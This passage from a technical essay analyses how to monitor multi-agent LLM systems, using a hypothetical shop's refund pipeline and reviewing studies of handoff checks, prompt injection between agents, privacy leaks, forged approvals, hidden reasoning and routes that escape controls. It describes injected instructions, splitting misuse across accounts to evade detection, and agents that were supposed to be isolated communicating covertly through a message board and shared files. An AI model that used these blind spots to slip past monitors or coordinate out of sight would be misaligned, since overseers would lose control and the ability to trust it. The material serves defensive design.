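Singh and Pawar conclude that errors become harder to recognise as the models transform them. This is plausible, because checking "costs rose 8.3%" means working backwards to the original figures. But the detection percentages are shares of all 346 errors, including any that a later model left out of its text. In a later experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash in all four roles and no checks, only 65.9% of the false figures were still in the Writer's output and 60.7% in the final report. If the first chain lost figures at a similar rate, missing errors could account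 for the whole fall in detection. The published counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because a false figure can disappear while a conclusion drawn from it remains.

Singh and Pawar also tried four other models as judges of the Researcher's output, where the errors should be easiest to find. The share of errors detected ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for a large Qwen 3.5 model. All four did best on percentages, because a large shift in a percentage often looks absurd, while a cost that is a fifth too high may look normal for the company's size. Newer models would probably score higher, but no judge can reliably reject a plausible figure without something to compare it with.

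### One check at the end or one at every handoff

The Gemini experiment compared three versions of the chain: one with no checks, one with a single check after the Reviewer, and one with a check, or gate, at each of the three handoffs. Each gate compared the figures with the reference figures and, if it found a mismatch, attached a note giving the next model the correct figure.

| | No checks | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
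|---|---|---|---|
| False figures still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Errors caught while a later model could still correct them | 0% | 0% | 76.9% |
| Errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Reports free of the false figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar argue that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one, but their experiment doesn't support so broad a claim. The end check ran after the last model and only recorded what it found, so it could not correct anything, and the 2.3-point difference between using it and using no checks is probably due to chance. In the first experiment, the comparison program still caught 67.1% of the errors in the Reviewer's output. An end check that could reject a report or send it back with corrections might have removed many of them, but Singh and Pawar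 did not test one.

The gates also had the correct answers, which a live monitor usually lacks. If the shop had a list of correct summaries, it wouldn't need model A. The GPT-4o judge's 72.0% is a better guide to what a monitor could do without a reference. A monitor at the model boundary can often do better because it has the customer's email from A's input, and trace identifiers link each email to its summary. In the financial chain, the monitor could similarly compare the Researcher's figures with the filings in the Researcher's input.

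In 87 of the 266 cases that the gates caught, the false figure disappeared but the next model did not replace it with the right one, which left a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar blame these gaps for most of the loss in quality. The quality score measured only internal consistency, so a consistent report built on a false figure could still score well.

Singh and Pawar also report a false-positive rate of 0.4%, because one of the 266 interventions was mistaken. This is the share of interventions that were wrong, not the share of correct figures that the gates flagged.

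### Why three gates found little more than one

Singh and Pawar offer a formula for predicting how many errors survive a chain of gates:

P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ₋₁

where n is the number of models and sₖ is the share of errors that gate k misses. The three gates flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the 346 errors, so the prediction is 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893, or about 10.6%.

The paper compares this prediction with the 16.2% of false figures that reached the final report, and attributes the difference to figures that the models had rounded or reformatted. But the Writer can leave out a false figure that passed every gate, so it is fairer to compare the prediction with the errors that no gate flagged. These made up 23.1% of the total, more than twice the prediction.

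The formula fails because it treats the gates' misses as independent. The first gate missed 85 errors. If the misses were independent, the second gate would have caught about 44 of those errors, but the second and third gates together caught five. All three gates ran the same comparison against the same reference figures, so a number format that made the first gate miss an error probably made the others miss it too.

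The third gate's low score is also misleading, because only 24.6% of the false figures were still in the Writer's text when the gate checked it. If all the errors it flagged were among these, it caught about 43% of the false figures that remained. Singh and Pawar take the score to mean that nearly 90% of errors cannot be recovered once they are in the prose.

Singh and Pawar advise operators to prioritize the first gate because the later gates found little that it had missed. Yet 70.2% of the false figures were still in the Analyst's output after the first gate had run, compared with 24.6% in the Writer's output after the second. The later gates may have helped by repeating corrections that the Analyst had ignored. The paper doesn't include a run with only the first gate, which would show how much the later ones contributed.

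Another gate, like the second stage of a cascade, would add more if it used different evidence. Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, makes the same point about models that vote. If they all rely on the same wrong source, they may all make the same error, so even a large majority can be wrong. Suppose the shop asked three guard models whether B's refund was justified and gave each only A's summary. All three could accept the false approval, so one guard with the original email would be more useful.

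### Giving later models the source

Errors don't always grow along a chain of models. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 short chains on questions from ten fields. They split each answer into claims and scored them from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims less supported by the evidence. In chains of three models, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, so the later answers contained less unsupported material. But factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

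Two differences from the financial chain may explain the better result. Each model received the original question and all the earlier answers, not just the latest text. The questions also covered general subjects, so a later model could often correct a mistake using what it learned in training. Models can probably reproduce general facts, such as how photosynthesis works, more reliably than a single line of a company's accounts.

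The shop could copy the first difference by giving model B the customer's email along with the summary. B might then detect that the customer had written "my supervisor". But B would also receive the hidden line in the doctored email, and B can issue refunds. Leaving the comparison to an exchange classifier on A's call would be safer because, even if the hidden line caused an error there too, the classifier has no refund tool.

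### Written rules in place of reference answers

An operator without reference answers can still write down what a handoff must never contain. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes software that checks each handoff against a contract, a written set of rules for the whole workflow. The rules cover, for example, permitted discounts, payout limits, required fields and the countries where medical data may be sent. The software uses no language model, so the same handoff always gets the same verdict. In one demonstration, a pricing agent gives a customer a 40% discount. The arithmetic is right, but the contract allows only 10%, so the software stops the handoff before the next agent writes the invoice.

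Elina tested the software on six simulated workflows, including insurance claims and hospital triage, with 6 to 15 agents each. The first version of the paper reported better results in all six. Elina then discovered that three of the scoring programs had counted any early stop as a success, even when nothing was wrong, and read through all 94 stops by hand.

| What the software stopped | Number of stops |
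|---|---|
| An error that Elina had planted | 45 |
| A genuine error that the agents had made themselves | 13 |
| A case that an agent rightly could not decide | 1 |
| Correct work | 35 |

Faults in the checking software caused all 35 false alarms. In 22 of them, a setting left over from earlier trials had made the checks too strict. In eight, the software treated a valid empty answer as missing information, such as when a patient had no known allergies. In another four, the contract required a payment, so the checks stopped agents that had correctly refused an insurance claim. When Elina counted stops with no verified cause as failed work, four of the six workflows did worse with the checks than without them. Elina has since fixed the faults and replayed the saved outputs, but has not repeated the live test.

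Wrong stops made up 37% of Elina's total, compared with 0.4% of Singh and Pawar's interventions. Singh and Pawar's gates had the right answer to each question, while Elina's software used general rules that someone had to write and connect to the right fields. A live system is more like Elina's, so its rules should also start in observe mode.

The shop's contract could require that a supervisor's approval appear in the shop's own records, which is the same rule a better action control would apply. Rules are much weaker against a false statement that breaks none of them. For example, if A writes that the kettle arrived broken when the customer said she had dropped it, the message still has every field and the correct amounts.

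### Instructions that spread between agents

An attacker can use a handoff to pass an instruction from one agent to the next. In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) describe a system from Oracle that checks the messages between agents as well as events inside each agent. The system's owner writes a role contract for every agent, called a charter, and a central configuration that lists which agents may contact each other. For model A, the rules might look like this:

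| Subject | Possible rule for model A | Method of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Route | A may write to B but not to the payment service | Code |
| Format | A sends plain text only | Code |
| Capability | A may not use the internet | Code |
| Type of content | No passwords or card numbers | Patterns or a classifier |
| Topic | No claim of approval without support from the shop's records | A guard model |

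The last rule follows one of the paper's sample charters, which forbids an agent from claiming approvals that no authorised user or system component gave it. To apply the rule to A's summary, the guard model needs information about where the approval came from.

Inside each agent, three more guard-model checks look for injections in users' messages, injections in tool results, and tool calls that don't serve the user's request. If a third party's agent doesn't allow checks inside it, only its messages get checked.

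MAS-Guard's four possible responses to a message or action are to allow it, block it, ask the user to confirm it, or give the agent feedback so that the agent can correct its course. The paper calls the last of these reflection.

If checks disagree, the strictest response applies. If they don't finish before a deadline (45 seconds in most of the tests), the message goes through. Reflection would be more useful than a block for the false approval, because A could rewrite the summary without the claim and the customer would still get an answer.

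Kachuee and colleagues tested MAS-Guard on six collections of attacks. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the agents' model, the attacks' overall success rate fell from 27.1% to 4.8%, and the agents' score on harmless tasks fell from 50.0% to 48.4%. Attack success also fell with two other models, from 30.6% to 4.2% for Meta's Muse Glimmer and from 30.9% to 8.8% for Grok 4.3.

These totals don't measure handoffs well, because more than half of the attacks (3,594 of 6,615) targeted single agents. On the four collections that involve several agents, the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Terra fell from about 14% to about 5%. Kachuee and colleagues also turned on the parts of the system separately, which is more informative. The table shows the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Terra in three of the collections and in all six together.

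| Checks switched on | Injections spreading between agents (ACIArena) | Private data leaks (AgentLeak) | Malicious tool use by one agent (ASB) | All six collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 23.1% | 44.6% | 27.1% |
| Inside each agent | 23.8% | 10.2% | 15.0% | 7.8% |
| Routes, formats and capabilities | 22.3% | 22.8% | 44.7% | 26.4% |
| Meaning of messages | 12.0% | 5.7% | 36.6% | 21.7% |
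| All of these | 11.0% | 5.0% | 13.2% | 4.8% |

On ACIArena, checks on the meaning of messages halved the attack success rate, while checks inside each agent made no measurable difference. An operator who looked only at the last column might miss this and decide that checks inside each agent are enough. In one ACIArena case, a compromised agent puts a real person's name into a piece of code and tries to persuade the other agents to keep it. The checks inside agents cover users' messages, tool calls and tool results, but they aren't meant for messages from other agents. The result therefore shows that a system has to inspect its handoffs, not that one type of guard model is better than another.

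Rules on routes and formats achieved little because most of the attacks used permitted routes and ordinary text. In another case, an attacker posing as a director of e-learning turned a request for one student's quiz into a request for every student's records. The message had a valid format, and the checks inside the agent let it through. Only comparing the request with the agent's charter showed that it went beyond the agent's job.

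The charters in these tests were unusually well suited to the attacks. A language model wrote them from each benchmark's documentation and sample cases not in the final test. The forbidden topics for ACIArena included the benchmark's own fictional identity and credentials, contact with outside servers, and tampering with answers. Each AgentLeak case had its own list of the fields the agents could and could not share. The shop would have to anticipate attacks with much less help, so its results would probably be worse. Protection also varied by model. With Grok 4.3, attacks on ACIArena still succeeded 26.6% of the time, down from 58.1%.

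FIDES, Microsoft's labelling system, did much better on ACIArena, where attacks against GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded only 1.2% of the time. It gives the model that plans the task a reference to untrusted text instead of the text itself. But the agents' score on harmless tasks fell to 43.3%, and attacks in the ASB collection still succeeded 39.3% of the time.

Kachuee and colleagues measured task completion only when there was no attack, but blocking an attack can also stop the user's task. In one ASB case, an attacker added an instruction to an ordinary request for a research summary. MAS-Guard blocked the whole message, so the attack failed but the user got no summary.

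### Private details in internal messages

Suppose the customer's email mentions her mother's medicine and A repeats this in the summary, although B doesn't need it to decide on a refund. C's reply doesn't mention the medicine, so checking the final reply wouldn't show that A had passed it on.

In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how often this happens. They wrote 1,000 scenarios about healthcare, finance, law and company administration, and ran them on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One agent coordinated each task and another did the work. A typical scenario had 29 sensitive fields, such as diagnoses and account numbers, but the task needed only three of them. The researchers counted a leak whenever an unnecessary field appeared in a place they monitored.

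| Place | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final output | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Any of the three | 68.9% |

In 41.7% of the runs, an internal message or the shared memory contained a leak but the final output did not. Since 68.9% of all runs had a leak, a check of final outputs alone would miss about 61% of the runs with leaks. The paper describes 41.7% as the share of violations that such a check would miss, but that figure is a share of all runs.

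If one agent sends a scheduling agent a diagnosis it doesn't need, that counts as a leak here, even if both agents belong to the same hospital and nobody outside ever reads the message. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe this as a breach of data minimisation, the legal principle that an organisation should use no more personal data than it needs. There is also a practical risk that the message may end up in a log or reach an agent that an attacker controls.

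Internal messages leaked in 69.3% of the harmless scenarios, about the same as in the attacked ones, so attacks were not the main cause. A smaller test of four popular agent frameworks, also without attacks, found lower rates of 28% to 35%. Rates varied widely by model. Internal messages leaked in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% with Mistral Large. All five models are now old. With GPT-5.6 Terra, Kachuee and colleagues found leaks in only 23.1% of attacked AgentLeak cases before adding any protection, although they monitored different places.

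Pattern matching misses most of these leaks because agents usually paraphrase, for example by writing that a balance exceeds $50,000 instead of giving the exact amount. On 1,000 labelled passages, searches for planted markers and known formats found 18% of the leaks, while a small guard model found 92.6%. The guard model also flagged 6.2% of the harmless passages, and those false alarms would add up over a long task.

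Filtering the final output doesn't stop leaks in what models pass to each other. In a separate test without attacks, a filter cut the leak rate in the final output from 48% to 1%, but the rate in internal messages and memory stayed at 31%. El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a prototype to mask unnecessary fields in both. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task completion also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed details that the prototype had masked.

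The prototype had a list of the fields each task required. The shop could write a similar list fairly easily, because B needs only the order number, the reason for the return and a few other facts. For an assistant that takes on any task, somebody would have to decide for each task what the next agent needs. In either case, the masking should happen before the first handoff, so that later calls don't copy the details.

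### Permissions that a sentence cannot grant

A check on the text of a handoff will sometimes miss a forged approval, and the consequences then depend on whether the system accepts text as permission to act. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, using a chain in which a Researcher gathers information, a Validator approves or rejects the task, and an Executor can change a database of email records. Of their 60 tasks, 24 were unsafe.

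Two checks could run before the Executor acted. The first required a signed token, a short code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Each token could be used once, for one task. The second ignored the Validator's approval and separately checked whether the rules allowed the action on that data.

In the first attack, a compromised Validator approved everything. The researchers assumed the worst and gave the attacker the signing key as well.

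| Checks before the Executor acts | Unsafe actions that ran |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Signed token only | 100% |
| Rules only | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

The rules provided all the protection here, because an attacker with the key can sign anything. A signature proves who issued an approval, but not that the approval was allowed. Tokens should still stop an attacker without the key, or one who tries to reuse an old approval, but Safin and colleagues did not test those cases.

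The 0% is also less impressive than it looks. The first set of rules copied the test's own labels of safe and unsafe tasks. The researchers then wrote a second set without using the labels, and it blocked every unsafe action too. But the same group wrote the tasks and both sets of rules, so the test shows that the Executor obeyed its rules but doesn't show that good rules are easy to write.

The second attack planted a forged approval in a document that the Researcher retrieved. The Validator, this time a working model, approved no unsafe tasks, but the forged approval also led it to reject 49.1% of the harmless ones. Token and rule checks can't fix those rejections, because they can only stop actions that the Validator has approved.

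Text inspection did help. Safin and colleagues added an Observer, a model that read the Researcher's summary and deleted any claim that somebody had already approved the task. The share of harmless tasks that the system blocked fell from 49.1% to 7.4%. The deletions also removed an obvious warning sign, and the Validator approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the checks before the Executor stopped all of those. The forged approvals in this test were blatant, so the Observer would probably find fewer of the subtle ones that A might write into a summary.

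The shop has reason to use both methods. If the refund tool checks the shop's own records for the supervisor's approval, neither the hidden line nor the customer's ambiguous "my supervisor" can release the money. An Observer between A and B could delete the claim, leaving B to judge the rest of the request on its merits. The permission check would not detect the mother's medicine in A's summary, or a summary that gives the wrong fault as the reason for the return. To find these problems, a person or a model still has to read what A passes to B.

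## What cannot be seen from the model boundary

A monitor that reads model inputs and outputs can detect a request for an action, but it cannot observe the action itself, which is what the shop cares about most. When model B returns a tool call to refund £38 on order 4471, no money moves until the harness contacts the payment service. The result appears in the monitored text only if the harness reports it to B in the next call.

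### From a request to its effect

The action can differ from the request. If the payment service is slow, the harness may time out and send the refund again, so one tool call leads to two payments. The refund tool may also do something missing from its description, such as closing the customer's account. Anthropic points out that its models receive only the developer's description of a tool and the result it returns, never the tool's code. A monitor that reads the same text has no more information. The result can also be misleading if the payment service accepts the refund but the customer's bank rejects it the next day.

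With a coding agent, the gap can be much wider. A call to install a software package is one short command, but the package may come with scripts that read files, start other programs and open network connections. None of this activity has to appear in the text returned to the model.

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, treats an attempt and its effect as two separate observations, and gives an exact condition for when a monitor has enough information. Let τ and τ′ be two possible histories of a system, obs(τ) the part of a history that the monitor receives, and b(τ) the correct answer to the question it is supposed to settle. A monitor can always answer correctly only if, for every pair of histories,

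obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′)

If two histories look the same to the monitor but need different answers, any answer it gives is wrong for one of them. If no such pair exists, each view has a single correct answer, which the monitor can in principle give. Suppose the harness paid the customer once in one history and twice in the other, and B received the same confirmation in both. A monitor of model calls can determine whether B asked for the right amount, but not whether the shop paid it, even with a better guard model. The shop needs another observation, or has to treat every timeout as a possible double payment.

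An operator's own filters can also create this problem. In one of Ferrando's examples, a filter drops the task's identifier, so an approval for one task looks like an approval for another. If a rule accepts only approvals from the last six events, a filter that discards some events makes an old approval look recent.

### Fifteen routes to an effect

Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure which of an agent's actions a control checks. They listed 15 routes by which a model's decision can lead to an effect, and eight arrangements of controls. For each combination, they worked out whether the control checks the action, another mechanism blocks it, or it goes ahead unchecked. The table counts only routes that a control checks in every deployment, not those where the check depends on how an operator connects the parts.

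| Arrangement | Routes checked, of 15 | What the control can read about an action |
|---|---|---|
| No control, or a proxy for model calls only | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for tool servers on the network | 1 | The full request to the tool |
| The same, with other network connections blocked | 1 | The full request to the tool |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | The full request to the tool |
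| The harness's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments, session |
| Harness permissions and a gateway | 5 | All of the above |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | Argument values |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses, history of programs |

The first row groups a monitor at the model boundary with no control at all. This is fair as a statement about actions but could mislead an operator, because a gateway that withholds B's tool call does prevent that refund. The gateway cannot, however, affect anything the harness does without a tool call, or what a tool does once it has started. Some products appear in more than one row. LiteLLM, for example, counts as a tool gateway when an operator routes tool traffic through it.

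The kernel is the core of the operating system, which programs have to go through to open files, start other programs or use the network. Five routes escape every arrangement above it:

1. A tool inside the harness's own program reads or writes a file directly.
2. The agent's code contacts a helper program on the same machine, which acts on the request or passes it on.
3. The agent leaves a job with a scheduler or another background service, which runs it later.
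4. A program that a tool started keeps running after the tool has returned.
5. A tool server sends a request of its own back into the harness.

A monitor of model calls may still capture some activity on these routes. If a model asks to change a file or schedule a job, the tool call usually contains the new text or the scheduling command, but the monitor can't record what the job does when it runs. If a tool server asks the harness to run a prompt, that prompt may cross the model boundary with nothing to show where it came from.

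Toyoda and colleagues then tested their predictions. They replayed the same 15 actions in every run, without a language model, while a separate sensor recorded events in the kernel. Because a control's log cannot list the actions that the control missed, their software compared the log with the sensor's records. Harness permissions and a gateway, used together, checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs, using credentials and opening network connections.

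ActPlane, a kernel-level product, checked seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls. Together, the two arrangements would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, all but one network message, although no run combined them. ActPlane's result is also well below the 13 routes in the table, which assume a control that watches every relevant kernel operation.

The 15 actions used only four of the 15 routes, so the rest of the table is based on analysis. Toyoda and colleagues drew up the list of routes in discussion with two AI models, and the list may be incomplete. "Checked" means only that an action passed a point where a control could have stopped it, so an action counts as checked even if a badly written rule wrongly allowed it.

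Hooks in the harness are the natural first addition for the shop. They can record the arguments that the harness actually used, each retry and the tool's reply, but the shop would have to write and maintain code for every harness. They also miss the five routes above. Kernel records can fill much of that gap, but they contain no message content and don't identify the tool or session behind an operation. They would show that the harness contacted the payment service at 14:02, but not that it paid £38. The sensor has to run on the agent's machine, where it also records unrelated programs, and ActPlane failed to load on two of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried. To find double refunds, the shop would do better to compare its tool calls with the payment service's statement.

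### Software that acts on plain text

Monitoring at the model boundary is useful when an action involves no tool call. One of the 15 routes is software that reads a model's ordinary text and acts on it. Toyoda and colleagues give the example of Aider, a coding tool that parses the model's response and changes files accordingly. Controls triggered by tool calls, whether in a gateway or in the harness, don't check these changes, but a monitor of raw output receives the whole response before Aider parses it.

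The shop could have such a route without realising it. Suppose somebody wrote a script that starts a payment when it finds "refund approved" in C's replies. A customer could then get the money by persuading C to repeat the phrase. Anthropic advises developers who extract decisions from text in this way to use a tool call instead.

Anthropic's *Thinking* warns that Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes tool calls as plain text when its reasoning is switched off. Most harnesses would presumably ignore such a call or show it to the user, but code that repairs malformed calls might run it. The monitor therefore needs information about what later software does with the text, because "refund approved" is harmless in a reply that only a person reads but may not be if a program acts on it. An inventory of every program that consumes model output would supply this information, but someone has to keep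 it current, and it will miss programs added since the last update.

### When blocking a request prevents the action

Ferrando proves that a check keeps unsafe actions from happening if four conditions hold.

1. Every action passes through a point where the check can stop it.
2. The system handles decisions and actions one at a time, so each decision takes account of everything that has already happened.
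3. The check rejects every unsafe action.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the check, really does stop the action.

A monitor of model calls can easily fail the second condition. Suppose the customer's email program sends her message twice, and two runs of B start within the same second. Both read an order record that shows no refund, and both request a £38 refund. Each request is correct given its input, but the customer receives £76. To prevent this, the payment step has to look up the order and mark it as refunded in one indivisible operation, which the shop's database has to provide.

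The monitor also has to distinguish attempted actions from completed ones in its memory. Suppose its rule is that nobody may ever request an unapproved refund. The first such request permanently breaks the rule, even if the monitor blocks it. A monitor that blocks whenever its rule is broken would then reject the customer's next request, even if a supervisor has approved it. Ferrando proposes logging the attempt but judging each new request by what has actually happened. Resetting the monitor after every rejection would be worse, because it could also erase the record of a genuine approval or its withdrawal.

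In *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, He and Yu (2026) move the check to just before an action is carried out. The model proposes an action and gives a justification, and separate software compares both with the state of the system. In a prototype for cloud computing, written rules stopped 93% of the unsafe proposals in the researchers' own benchmark, and a check that each proposal fitted its justification and context stopped the other 7%. The median delay was 12.4 milliseconds.

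He and Yu's results depend on the assumptions that every change to the system goes through this software and that its snapshot of the system contains everything relevant to the decision. The shop's version would need access to live orders and payments, including any refunds that employees made by telephone.

The design protects confidential details by giving the model disguised identifiers, and the software restores the real ones only after it has approved the action. A monitor at the model boundary might therefore see a request to shut down a server but be unable to tell whether the server is a spare machine or the main customer database.

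### Reasoning that the provider withholds

The provider withholds some information from the text. For example, three large providers do not return the model's reasoning in full. Jia and colleagues found that part of the decision to follow an injection can form in that reasoning.

According to Anthropic, no setting returns a Claude model's raw reasoning. Its newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, return empty reasoning blocks unless the developer asks for a summary, which a different model writes. OpenAI also provides summaries on request and otherwise reports only the number of reasoning tokens, according to its guide *Reasoning models*, which uses GPT-5.5 as its example. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, Gemini models return only the final output by default, and developers can turn on summaries, though these may be empty. All three companies can return the reasoning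 in encrypted form for the application to send back in later calls, but the monitor cannot read it.

In the sample response in OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so a monitor would receive only the other 162, or 14% of what the model wrote. A model can also use up its output limit while reasoning, in which case the operator pays for a response with no visible text.

Asking for summaries of the reasoning is the cheapest improvement, because Anthropic charges for the full reasoning whether or not it returns a summary. The main drawback is that a streamed answer starts later. But a summary may leave out the sentence that matters. Suppose model A reasons that the doctored kettle email contains an instruction about approval, that the instruction probably comes from the shop, and that it should therefore comply. A summary could reduce this to "identifying the main points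 of the customer's request". Telling the model to write its reasoning into the answer may not work either, because several of Anthropic's newer models may refuse such requests. These refusals have their own category, which the people running a monitor should expect to see in its logs.

Fuller access requires the provider's help or a different model. A provider could check the raw reasoning against the shop's rules and return only a verdict, which the shop could not verify. An operator that runs an open model on its own hardware can read all the reasoning and use activation probes, but it has to pay for the hardware and may have to accept a weaker model. Even the full reasoning is only more model output, and it may omit what led to the decision.

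### Tools inside the provider's service

Suppose the shop lets model B use Anthropic's web search to look for product recalls, and B puts the customer's name and her mother's illness in the query. The monitor can read the query in the response, but by then the search has usually run. Anthropic's *Server tools* describes an exception. If the model calls one of Anthropic's tools and one of the application's own tools at the same time, Anthropic returns the response first and runs its tool only after the application's next request. A long turn can also pause with a tool still waiting to run. In both cases, a gateway could stop the tool from running by withholding the next request. The gateway has to recognise these cases by the missing tool result, because the response contains no other marker.

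The search results are harder to inspect than the query. Anthropic's *Web search tool* shows that each result gives the page's address, title and last update in plain text, but encrypts its content. If the model cites the page, the response also quotes up to 150 characters of it. An injection anywhere else on the page would reach the model but not the monitor. In newer versions of the tool, the model can write code that filters the results before it reads them, and a developer can leave those results out of the response. Page fetching is easier to monitor, at least in Anthropic's example, where the response includes the article's text.

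OpenAI returns the sources of a web search, the output of code it ran and the passages found by a file search only if the request asks for them. The shop should request and store them, since they will otherwise be missing from its log.

The shop could also limit B's searches. Anthropic lets developers list permitted sites and cap the number of searches in a turn, so the shop might let B search only a product-safety regulator's site. That would exclude injections from most of the web, but the query would still mention the illness. If the shop used its own search tool, it could check the query before sending it and the results before B read them. But it would have to build and maintain the tool and pay for an extra model call after each round of searches, and it still wouldn't know what the search company did with the query.

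Providers have begun to run teams of agents as well. With OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a beta feature for GPT-5.6 models, one request can start a main agent that creates subagents, sends them messages, gives them more work and interrupts them. By default, up to three subagents work at once, but there is no fixed limit on their total number or on how many levels deep they can be nested. The application still runs its own tools, but OpenAI carries out the actions that coordinate the agents, though the response can list those actions.

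If the shop ran A, B and C this way, its monitor could not stop A's summary before B read it. All the agents in a request have the same tools, so A, which reads emails from strangers, would also gain access to the refund tool. The shop could instead keep the three models in separate requests, as they are now. It would have to write its own code to coordinate them and accept some delay, but every handoff would cross the model boundary.

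OpenAI's *Agents API* hides even more of the system. OpenAI runs the harness, stores the session and summarises earlier work when the history gets long. The application sends tasks and receives events. A gateway between the application and OpenAI would capture those tasks and events, but it would miss the full input of each model call and any summary that had replaced part of the history.

An operator can recover some visibility by having the agent work on the operator's own machine, where kernel records would show the files it opened and the programs it ran. Whichever machine the agent uses, OpenAI stores the same data, and the Agents API does not support zero data retention, under which the provider keeps none of the customer's data.

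### Agents that show only their messages

The payment company's agent that could replace model B is opaque. Kachuee and colleagues contrast opaque agents with instrumentable ones, whose software has points where a guard can inspect an event and stop it, even if the guard has no access to the model's weights or hidden reasoning.

An opaque agent can also change without the shop noticing. The company might switch to a cheaper model, pass the summary to another company's agent, or keep a record of the mother's illness, and the reply would still be "Refund issued". Ferrando cautions that receiving a remote agent's status updates gives the shop no control over it.

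The most useful addition would be evidence from the payment company, such as a receipt for each action, a list of the other services involved and notice of any change of model. The shop would have to negotiate for this, and a small customer may not get it. The evidence would also cover only what the company records and chooses to share. Published information is a poor substitute. He and Yu cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, which surveyed 30 deployed agents. Only four came with safety evaluations of the agent itself, and 25 disclosed no internal safety results.

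Without the company's help, the shop can send invented cases with known correct answers every week. This costs little and would reveal some changes in behavior, though perhaps not a fault that affects only unusual refunds. The shop can also restrict the agent's access to its systems, for example by letting it return money only to the account that paid, which limits the damage but doesn't make the agent easier to observe.

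These measures assume that the shop's software still directs the work. MAS-Guard, a system by Kachuee and colleagues, can include opaque agents only if the layer connecting all the agents is trusted and open to inspection. If the payment company's agent took over coordination and called models A and C itself, the shop could not independently check those models' messages.

### Facts outside the text

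Model C's reply to the customer is that £38 will reach her account within three days. This agrees with B's decision and the payment service's confirmation, so a guard that compares the reply with C's input does not flag it. But the reply is false if her bank closed the account last week. Comparing a reply with the model's input tests only whether the two are consistent, and the input may be incomplete, out of date or wrong.

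The monitor needs a source that C did not use to check whether C's reply is true. For example, it could query the payment service for the refund's current status before the reply goes out. Each source adds delay and another connection to maintain, and gives the monitor access to data that an intruder would want. The shop would probably reserve these checks for statements about money and safety.

Some facts become available only later. The shop could compare a month's replies with the refunds that arrived and work out how often C's promises were wrong. That would be too late for the customers concerned, but it would measure the error rate more reliably than having another model judge the replies. Other facts, such as whether the kettle is really broken, are not in any database, so neither the models nor the monitor can check them. The shop can find out about the kettle only by asking for it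 back.

### Misuse spread over sessions and accounts

Someone claims refunds on twelve kettles under twelve names. Each email is polite, each order exists, and each refund is below the £100 limit, so a monitor that judges one call at a time has no reason to stop any of them. But B's tool calls send all twelve refunds to the same bank account number, so the gateway received the whole pattern, spread across separate calls. Detecting it requires keeping data between calls, such as a running count of refunds per bank account.

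The same applies to a user who divides a harmful project into ordinary questions and asks each in a new session. A monitor can look for weak signs of misuse and add them up for each account. Suppose a cheap classifier finds 1% of ordinary calls slightly suspicious, and 5% of calls by people misusing the service. A single alarm says little. The chance of at least k alarms in n independent calls, each with alarm probability p, is

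P(at least k) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j calls from n. If the operator reviews every account with at least five alarms in 100 calls, it will review about 0.3% of ordinary accounts and 56% of those that misuse the service.

This is a large improvement over judging single calls, but rare misuse is still hard to find. If 100 of a million accounts misuse the service, the operator would review about 3,400 ordinary accounts to find 56 of those 100. The rule is also easy to avoid. If a user spreads the same 100 calls over 20 accounts, five calls each, an account reaches five alarms only if every call raises one. For any one account, the chance of that is 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million.

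The operator then has to work out which accounts belong together, for example from payment cards, network addresses or repeated wording. It has to store identifying information for longer, which increases the harm if somebody steals the logs. It will also link some unrelated accounts, because families, offices and universities often share a network address.

The shop and its provider each have only part of the evidence. The shop knows its customers but not what they ask elsewhere. The provider handles calls from thousands of companies, but all the shop's customers may reach it under the shop's single key, and it can't tell them apart unless the shop sends a coded identifier for each one. If the provider has agreed to keep no data, it also has no earlier text to compare. The two could detect more patterns by cooperating, but customers would lose some privacy. They would still miss a user who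 takes half the questions to another provider, or to an open model at home.

### Messages between agents that should be isolated

Agents can also exchange information through any place that several of them can reach, such as a file, a code repository or the notes field of an order. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board during a cybersecurity evaluation (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

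Messages between agents may cross the model boundary in plain text without looking like messages. One agent can send a message through a tool call that writes to a file, and another can receive it in the result of a tool call that reads the file. The monitor has both texts, but each can look like ordinary record-keeping, and a monitor that treats every task separately will not connect them.

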